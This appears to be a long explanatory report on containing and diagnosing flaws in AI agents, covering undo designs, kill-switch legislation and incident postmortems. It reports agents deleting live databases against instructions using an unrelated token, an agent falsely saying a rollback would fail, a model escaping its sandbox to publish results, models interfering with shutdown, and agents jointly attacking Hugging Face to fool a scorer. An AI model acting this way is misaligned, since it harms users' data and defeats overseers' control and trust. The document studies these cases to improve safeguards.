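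| Approval for irreversible steps | A person confirms before the agent deletes, pays or publishes | People who approve requests all day may stop reading them |
| Separate backups | A copy sits where the agent's credentials don't work | Restoring it loses whatever changed since the last copy |
| Tested shutdown | Staff practise stopping every running copy | Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done |

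A cap lets a company calculate its worst case without knowing anything about the flaw. If the refund agent can pay out no more than $2,000 a day, it can't lose the shop more than $80,000 in 40 days.

Staff need to practice shutting a system down because they may not know about every copy of it. In July, for example, OpenAI missed a checkpoint in its first search. Responders also need a stop command that works on everything, even when they have an agreed rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for judging severe alerts.

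Least privilege is becoming more common after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI reduced its standing privileges (access that stays on even when no one is using it) and removed some shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also reviewed each workload before letting it resume. House Republicans have proposed the AI INSIGHT Act, which would help federal agencies restrict each AI agent to the access its job requires and shut it off if necessary (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*).

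### Acting first and checking afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early design for agents whose actions people can undo. People usually check an agent's code or commands before they run, but code is hard to read. Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge a result more easily than a plan. They therefore propose that the agent act first and a person check the result afterwards, provided that the person can reverse the action or that any damage is limited to what the person can accept. They call this limit damage confinement.

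When the agent posts a message through another company's service, the GoEx software looks in a table for the action that reverses it, such as deleting the message. If the table has no match, a language model writes a reversal, and the software records whether it worked. A newly written reversal is therefore not guaranteed to work the first time. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and let the agent use only the actions listed there.

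GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. In reversal, the language model writes an operation that should cancel the change, and the software tests the change and its reversal on a small artificial copy. In versioning, the database keeps the change pending until the user accepts or cancels it. Versioning reliably restores the old state, but other users may have to wait while a change is pending. For files, GoEx uses Git, a program that stores past versions, and confines the agent to the folder that Git tracks.

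Reversing a long task step by step is risky. If each reversal works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task is fully reversed only about 37 percent of the time. Restoring a saved copy of the whole system avoids this, but it also discards any changes other people have made since. A system can instead group related actions between save points, so that a user can undo one group and leave the rest.

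An email can be recalled only briefly after it is sent, so for email GoEx falls back on damage confinement. A user might let the agent read messages but not send them. GoEx also gives the agent credentials only for the services that a request names. It identifies those services by searching the request for their names. This method is crude, because a request that mentions a bank in passing could give the agent the bank's credentials.

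Patil and colleagues built working software but did not measure how often it recovers from real mistakes. The language model can write the action, its reversal and the test of that reversal, so one misunderstanding could make all three wrong. An action also becomes harder to undo over time, because other changes build on it. If an agent sets the wrong price for a product at nine o'clock, the shop can correct the price in seconds, but by noon 200 customers may have paid the wrong amount.

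### Two deleted databases

Two accidents with coding agents show how much recovery depends on what people set up beforehand. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

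The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's claim about whether data can be recovered is therefore worth checking against the manual.

The second accident happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

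The agent found a token, a kind of stored password, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. One request deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

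Railway recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, mentions off-site copies that the company keeps for disasters. These probably made the recovery possible, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so directly.

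| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent could delete live data | Replit had not separated development from live databases | A stored token gave access to the whole account |
| Instruction the agent ignored | A freeze on all changes | A rule against destructive commands |
| What made recovery possible | A rollback that the customer could start himself | The hosting provider, probably using off-site copies |
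| Time to recovery | Customer reported the loss and the recovery on the same day | About three days |
| Main repair | Separate development and live databases | A 48-hour undo period for deletions through the API |

Faster discovery would have done little to reduce the harm in either case. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes (D in the earlier sum), so almost all of the harm came during the three days of recovery (R). A rollback that Crane could start himself would have prevented far more of it than a faster alert.

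Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but its API, which programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups too. An undo feature protects people only if it covers every way of taking the same action, and agents often use interfaces that were designed for other software.

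Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway let customers narrow a token's access. Crane wrote that it didn't. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that customers could have chosen, but concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab works for Railway. Their accounts are partly compatible, because the stored tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, such as in one project, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do. Even a token limited to the right project might have allowed the deletion.

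In both accidents, the agent had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that instructions are only advice, and that real limits belong in the token system and the software that carries out deletions. Both companies' repairs support his conclusion, because they changed what an agent can do rather than relying on firmer instructions.

The repairs do not fully protect live data. According to Replit's documentation, its agent can no longer modify a live database, but when the user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. If the agent wrongly deletes a column in development, publishing the app could therefore still delete live data. A standard rollback also leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring live data requires a separate procedure.

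Undo windows are also short compared with the time it takes to discover many errors. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it typically keeps up to seven days of history. That is long enough to recover a missing database, which people notice at once, but not to correct a series of slightly wrong refunds. Replit charges for storing a live database's history, which grows as more data changes. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, 60 days of history for a database that changes by 50 gigabytes a day would cost $60 a month. A hosted database service may charge many times that, but the history could still be well worth the price to a business that depends on its bookings.

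### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI withdrew authority from a model that works on its own for very long periods, and later restored part of that authority inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the pause. In one case, staff had told the model to post its result from a public benchmark only in the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the result.

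OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries credit it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The post did no obvious harm, but if the model had published a customer's data, closing the post would not have undone the disclosure.

In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a security check. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of its actions. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI rated every failure they missed as low severity. In one, the model tried to stop every process it was permitted to stop on its machine,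 but the command timed out. If the command had worked, the model's permissions would have limited the damage, since the monitor had missed it.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI judged severity itself and few people were using the model. The limits also covered only one kind of use, and the Hugging Face breach came through a different one, the company's evaluations.

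### From restrictions to shutdown

A developer can respond to a flaw in a released model without withdrawing the model altogether. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a range of responses for use after release. The examples below are invented and concern an agent that sometimes sends customers' documents to the wrong people.

| Response | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
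| Restrict users | Suspend the accounts where the errors are happening | Everyone else's work |
| Limit how often people can use it | Allow each account 50 runs a day | All kinds of work, at a slower pace |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Switch off the email tool | Work that doesn't need email |
| Restrict uses | Forbid work with medical or payroll records | Less sensitive work |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it for everyone | Nothing |

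According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), developers can combine these responses, and need thresholds for using them as well as continuous logging and monitoring. In this example, switching off email would stop the known harm with little disruption, whereas limiting runs would only slow it down. Shutdown makes more sense when nobody yet knows which feature is responsible. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives to acting. A company that withdraws its model for a week may lose customers to a rival that doesn't fix a similar flaw.

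Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (2026) in the US Congress on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, to report incidents and to preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown to match the severity of an incident.

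The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

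Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, among other events, but the bill might not have applied to that breach. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. This is a large gap, because many of the known incidents of 2026 began in tests.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and that the Republican Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch. But on 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should include.

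### What limits cost

Patil and colleagues point out that an agent with no credentials is perfectly safe but much less useful. Even a moderate limit can cost more than it saves. In the refund example, suppose staff need two minutes per refund and cost $30 an hour. Handling 500 refunds a day would then cost $500 a day, or $20,000 over 40 days, to prevent $10,000 in losses.

A more selective limit may work better. If the largest 5 percent of refunds account for half of the losses, staff could check those 50 a day for $2,000 over the same period and still save the $10,000. This approach requires knowing which cases are likely to cause losses, which is easier with payments than with, say, legal advice.

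Approval can also become routine. Someone who has approved 999 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need nearly 17 hours of approvals at a minute each. If only the irreversible actions need approval, and there are 20 of them, approving them takes 20 minutes. Showing people the result instead of the command also helps, such as "this will delete 40,000 bookings". To do this, Patil and colleagues suggest dry runs, in which a service predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message.

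A company can measure whether its approval process still works by planting test requests that reviewers should refuse but that do no harm if approved. If reviewers approve 15 out of 50, the process probably stops only about 70 percent of bad actions, and the company should not rely on it alone to protect anything it can't restore.

Restricting use can also hide flaws that wider use would reveal. Changing a often changes D, although the formula for harm treats them as separate. For example, people need about 300,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing the earlier flaw that affects 1 in 100,000 runs. If they can find it only by encountering it in use, a service with 5 million runs a day reaches that number in under two hours, whereas a trial with 1,000 runs a day takes 300 days. About three faulty runs happen first in either case, so the smaller trial does not reduce the harm before discovery,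 and it gives the developer 300 days in which to train a successor on the flawed model.

Limiting the number of runs still reduces harm after people discover a flaw, because each day of repair allows another 50 faulty runs at the large service and almost none in the trial. It also reduces harm before discovery when people find flaws on a fixed schedule, such as a monthly audit. Otherwise, it is better to reduce h, the harm per action, and let the agent run often enough for problems to appear. A developer can do this by giving many users an agent whose actions they can undo, or by widening access in stages.

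An agent without permission to delete anything can't do so by mistake, and the software can record the attempt so that people can still discover the flaw. If Crane's token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, and Crane could have learned about the agent's behaviour from a log entry instead of an empty database.

### Failures that nobody can safely test for

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some failures can't be safely tested for in advance. A company can test whether an agent misuses a payment account by giving it one with $100 in it, but it can't safely test what an agent would do with enough authority to cause a disaster, because an agent that failed the test would cause the disaster.

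A company could build an imitation of the setting where an agent would have much greater authority, but the agent may behave differently in the imitation. OpenAI's models, for example, could be far less likely to attack infrastructure under ChatGPT's production settings than under others. This shows that a change of setting can matter a great deal, though not how an agent would behave with much greater authority.

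Even if behaviour in tests carried over perfectly to deployment, testing would become impractical as the stakes rose. By the earlier arithmetic, a system that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. If the worst failure costs $10,000, the expected loss is at most about $10 per run. If it costs $1 billion, the expected loss could be as high as about $1 million per run, and lowering that limit to $10 would take 300 million runs without a failure.

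Carlsmith's argument is weaker for failures that also appear when little is at stake. If an agent tends to use access tokens it finds in unrelated files, it can do so in a test environment with worthless data, where a developer can correct it. The argument applies mainly to failures that depend on having real authority, such as an agent that behaves well until it has access to something it can't reach in any test. More low-stakes testing won't show whether an agent will fail this way, so the company has to decide whether the agent needs the authority at all. If it does, the company can divide the authority, for example by letting the agent prepare a large transfer and requiring a person with separate credentials to send it.

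## Testing rival explanations before choosing a repair

Limits on an AI system's authority keep the damage small while people look for a flaw's cause. If they settle on the wrong cause, they will have to discover the flaw again. Their repair may stop the behaviour that people complained about, so they stop looking while the real cause keeps producing effects elsewhere.

Suppose the company whose model deletes failing tests adds a filter that blocks deletions, and the complaints stop. If training rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, it may now rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The delay in discovery would then start again on the day of the repair, and it could last longer than the first because staff think they have fixed the problem. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Its engineers rebuilt the package store, then took another two weeks to discover that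 the agents' behaviour had not changed.

### A procedure for diagnosis

1. List the causes that could each produce the behaviour, including dull ones such as a broken task or chance.
2. Find a situation in which those causes would lead to different behaviour.
3. Run the cheapest test that creates this situation.
4. Repair the cause that best fits the result.
5. Check the repair on cases that played no part in the diagnosis.

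The second step is the easiest to skip. Reproducing a failure 1,000 times shows that it is real, but it doesn't help the developer decide which cause to repair if every cause on the list would produce the same failures.

The last step guards against a repair that works only on the examples engineers used to develop it. If they reword an instruction until it works on 20 recorded failures, its success on those 20 is weak evidence that it will work on others. A team with 100 recorded failures could diagnose the flaw from 60 and leave the other 40 unread until the repair is ready. Even if the repair works on all 40, it could still fail in up to about 7 percent of such cases.

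### An invented example with two causes

Suppose an agent sometimes keeps working after its user tells it to stop. The developer thinks the cause is either unclear instructions or a habit, learned in training, of finishing tasks no matter what, and considers the two equally likely. Rewriting the instructions takes an hour, but retraining takes weeks.

The developer tries a clearer instruction. If unclear wording is the cause, it estimates a 0.9 chance that this will stop the behaviour. If the cause is a trained habit, the chance is 0.3, because a clear instruction can sometimes suppress a habit without removing it. Suppose the behaviour stops. By Bayes' rule,

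chance that unclear wording was the cause = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

There is still a 25 percent chance that the easy repair has only hidden a trained habit. If the behaviour had continued, the chance of a trained habit would have risen to 87.5 percent.

The test reduces the developer's chance of choosing the wrong repair from 50 percent to an average of 20 percent. If a wrong repair costs $1 million by the time anyone notices, the test is worth up to $300,000.

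These figures depend on how differently the two causes respond to the test. If a clear instruction would stop a trained habit 80 percent of the time, success would raise the chance that unclear wording is the cause only to 53 percent. A second, independent test as good as the original could raise that chance from 75 to 90 percent, but another rewording of the same instruction would not be independent. A better test would be to try the unclear instruction on a checkpoint from before the suspected training. If the behaviour appears there too, that training can't be the whole cause.

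Now suppose the company has deleted the model. Its transcripts show what the agent did under the unclear instruction, but not what it would have done under a clear one, so the two explanations remain equally likely. The company could test the model's successor instead, but the successor was trained differently, so the result is weaker evidence about the original. If the successor's chances of stopping are 0.7 under one explanation and 0.5 under the other, the test reduces wrong repairs only from 50 to 40 percent. The company may have to pay for both repairs because it can't tell which one it needs.

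### Models that interfered with shutdown

In July 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems and notified them partway through that their computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes interfered even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and three other models never interfered at all.

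This might suggest that some models try to preserve themselves. But the instructions also conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the maths.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
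|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply if a shutdown notice comes | 84% |
| Instructions say that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's figure for o3 because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each.

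The last version is especially useful because it distinguishes two of the explanations. A model that resists shutdown to preserve itself has as much reason to resist after the maths as during it, while one that resists only to finish the maths has less reason once it is done.

However, the clearer instructions both put shutdown first and explained how to comply, because in some runs Gemini had apparently thought it should comply by doing nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Gemini also often wondered in its reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the failures in the original version, and in 89 percent of the far fewer failures that remained when it was told in advance to comply.

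Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the interference but didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own test, Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs.

Palisade later published results for more models. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, strict instructions reduced interference in most of them, but in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93 to 97 percent. A rise that small could easily be chance if there were about 100 runs of each version. Either way, the stricter wording didn't help with Grok 4. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. In February 2026, Palisade reported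 similar behaviour in a model controlling a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

| Explanation | If shutdown clearly takes priority | If shutdown comes after the task | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | Rewrite the instructions |
| Trained habit of finishing tasks | Behaviour may persist | Behaviour stops | Change what training rewards |
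| Preference for survival | Behaviour may persist | Behaviour persists | Find what in training produced the preference |

Unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour of Gemini, o3 and o4-mini but explain Grok 4's poorly, so the correct diagnosis may differ between models. Unclear instructions and a habit of finishing tasks can also both contribute, since a model with that habit will tend to treat an unclear instruction as permission to finish.

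The evidence for a survival drive is mixed. All the models Palisade tested interfered substantially more often when it warned them that they would never run again. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's similar warning had no effect once the instructions were clear. Palisade notes that its warning was unrealistic and that the models probably took it for fiction. One of its researchers said the group mostly didn't consider a survival drive a good explanation. The two groups therefore disagree more about how reliably clear instructions remove the behaviour than about its cause.

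Palisade also found a reason to distrust models' explanations of their own behavior. Some models said they had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came from the user, whose instructions ranked below the developer's. When Palisade moved the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt, the models interfered with shutdown more often, although they should have done so less often if their explanation had been right.

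One reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the models behaved as though an automated grader would score them. The reader rewrote the instructions so that a model would earn points for allowing the shutdown, and thought the results fit this explanation better than a survival instinct. But the reader had refined the wording on two of the tested models, and warned that those two models' results deserved less weight.

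A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post raised the main objection to their reading, arguing that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's reasoning that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. The same reasoning could still lead to trouble in situations the instruction doesn't mention, and nobody can list them all in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model pursuing a goal from its instructions is much less worrying than one with a lasting goal of its own, because developers can also write limits into the instructions and say that those limits take priority.

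The disagreement is about whether such limits will still hold in more capable models that have had more training on long tasks. The researcher conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have been enough in this test, because the model couldn't infer that intent. This is a good reason to treat the clear instruction as a useful repair for this case while still checking what training rewards.

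### Comparisons that would change the diagnosis

An AI system is "scheming" when it secretly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say they think much of the research on scheming has skipped the early steps of diagnosis. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

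The ape researchers recorded impressive moments, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, all of them part of a repeated request for an orange.

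Summerfield and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for the shutdown tests. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. It may switch between the two, which nobody would find alarming. If it resists shutdown about as often as it changes desserts, the conflict between instructions explains the behaviour, and no more frightening explanation is needed. If it resists shutdown much more often, something about shutdown itself is affecting its behaviour.

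Summerfield and colleagues also object to treating perfect behaviour as the baseline, because models make random errors. One study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though the model may just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's stronger finding, that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games.

Summerfield and colleagues show that many claims about scheming lack support, but those claims could still be true. A study without a control doesn't test the harmless explanation either. The team says it wants better evidence because it takes the risks seriously, and it warns that researchers who worry about dangerous AI may be too quick to see it. Developers have the opposite temptation, since calling an incident a configuration error allows a cheaper repair and makes the company look better.

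### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Summerfield and colleagues criticise researchers for drawing large conclusions from invented scenarios. OpenAI's agents broke into real systems at Hugging Face, but people still disagree about why. One practical version of the question is which change in circumstances would have made the agents stop.

OpenAI reports that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and attacked it to solve those tasks. An early account by The Decoder said the goal was to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

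The best evidence for this second view is that the agents already had the answers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into a target program. Within hours of setting up their main message board in July, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

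The two accounts are partly compatible. "Solving the task" can mean getting a passing score by any method, and different agents may have had different reasons. On 8 July, before most of the work on the scorer, agents were asking one another for evaluation material stored at Hugging Face. In May, an agent had searched the site for a file its task required.

Neither account fully explains why so many agents joined in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board as the attack developed, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. An agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do that. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

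| Possible cause | Repair it suggests | What the repair alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for answers | Keep solutions off any system that agents can reach | Agents that have an answer but expect the scorer to reject it |
| Learning how to fool the scorer | Protect the scorer and past transcripts, and stop rewarding attempts to fool it | Agents that find some other way to cheat |
| Impossible tasks | Remove them, or give credit for reporting them | Cheating on tasks that are merely hard |
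| Helping other agents | Separate the agents and train them to refuse improper requests | Agents that cheat alone |

Impossible tasks deserve attention whichever explanation is right. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents can't break into 30 to 40 percent of its target programs by the intended method, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually working on one of these.

The easiest repair, telling agents that the scorer checked only the flag, could have been misleading. Many of them might have submitted the flags they had generated and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have had no attack to investigate and would have recorded the cheating as high scores.

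An experiment could separate the first two causes. OpenAI could give agents an impossible task in a sealed environment, varying whether they already have the flag and whether they know exactly how the scorer works. Agents that are looking for answers should stop searching if they have the flag, while agents that are searching because they are unsure about the scorer should stop only if they are told how it works. But OpenAI had restricted access to the main model, and results from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only a few of the agents, might not apply to it.

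### Three faults at once at Anthropic

A list of rival causes can also mislead people into choosing only one. In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected from 4 September |
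| Stray characters and obvious errors in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | Rolled back from 4 September |

The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Then two more faults began within about a day of each other. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that change. If a user's request went to a wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

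The third fault's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word and added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision. They corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. Their diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and the deeper fault had gone unnoticed for about eight months.

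That fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers were using debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. This removed the source of the errors without requiring engineers to list every condition that triggered them.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed. Averages can also hide a fault. In an invented example, using the wrong server reduces the success rate on a test from 70 to 50 percent, but only 0.8 percent of requests go there, so the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that fall would take about 1.3 million trials in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups in a staged release. Comparing the wrong server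 directly with the right one would take about 100 trials in each group. So it helps to identify early which servers, users or versions each possible cause would affect, and compare them with the unaffected ones.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. These rules protect people who never agreed to help with an investigation. To avoid some of this conflict between privacy and diagnosis, Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, which doesn't require reading private conversations, and to build better tools for investigating problems that users choose to report.

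### The Claude Code complaints

Seven months later, users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again describes three separate causes.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. When users said the tool seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change. That would have been the right repair if users hadn't known about the setting. But most users kept the lower default, and Anthropic restored the higher one on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

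On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

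On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers then ran ablations with a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
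|---|---|---|
| Where the causes were | Servers and the software that runs the models | Settings, memory handling and instructions in the product |
| First cause to last repair | 44 days | 47 days |
| What hid a fault | An old workaround | Two unrelated experiments |
| What helped find the causes | User reports and attempts to reproduce the faults | User reports and ablations |

The second episode lasted about as long as the first, but Anthropic could immediately rule out a large group of causes by confirming that the systems for running the models were unaffected. That left the product built on top of them. Its new tests from 2025 may have helped, though the company doesn't say so. Tests of the servers would not have caught a poor default setting.

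Ablations have limits when causes interact. Anthropic says the length instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the instructions. Removing one line at a time can also miss a fault if either of two lines is enough to cause it, because the remaining line still produces the fault. A set of 20 instructions has 190 possible pairs, so testing every combination would take a lot of work. Engineers can instead add changes one at a time and wait between them. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable.

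Anthropic also plans to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as its customers. That should make faults easier to reproduce, but the company will still need different versions to test new features.

### Acting before the cause is known

People can suffer harm while engineers test rival explanations. If a flaw does $50,000 of damage a day and diagnosis takes ten days, waiting costs $500,000. The test in the earlier example was worth at most $300,000, so the developer would do better to guess.

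A team can contain a flaw before diagnosing it, because containment needs only a rough idea of where the harm comes from. Suppose switching off one feature stops the damage and costs $5,000 a day in lost use. Ten days of diagnosis then cost $50,000, and testing the rival explanations is clearly worthwhile.

In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the word-choice fault in that model after a long investigation. They had rolled back the change in Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but left it in Opus 3 until 12 September, when user reports pointed to that model. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the affected models that evening. Rolling back every model with the new code on 4 September would have spared Opus 3's users eight days of the fault, though it might also have undone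 useful improvements in models that were working properly.

Sometimes a developer can skip the diagnosis. If two repairs are easy and don't interfere with each other, making both may take less work than finding out which one is needed. But then nobody learns which repair worked, so the developer may keep an unnecessary restriction for years and still not know what to change in the next model. When a flaw can't be contained, as with published weights, a quick repair based on a guess may also be better than a careful one a month later.

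Containment can also remove the pressure to find the cause. Once the complaints stop, the engineers move to other work and the temporary measure stays in place. It helps to record that the cause is still unknown, name someone to find it, and set a date to switch the measure off in a test environment. If Anthropic had done that with its December workaround, it might have found the deeper fault before any customer did.
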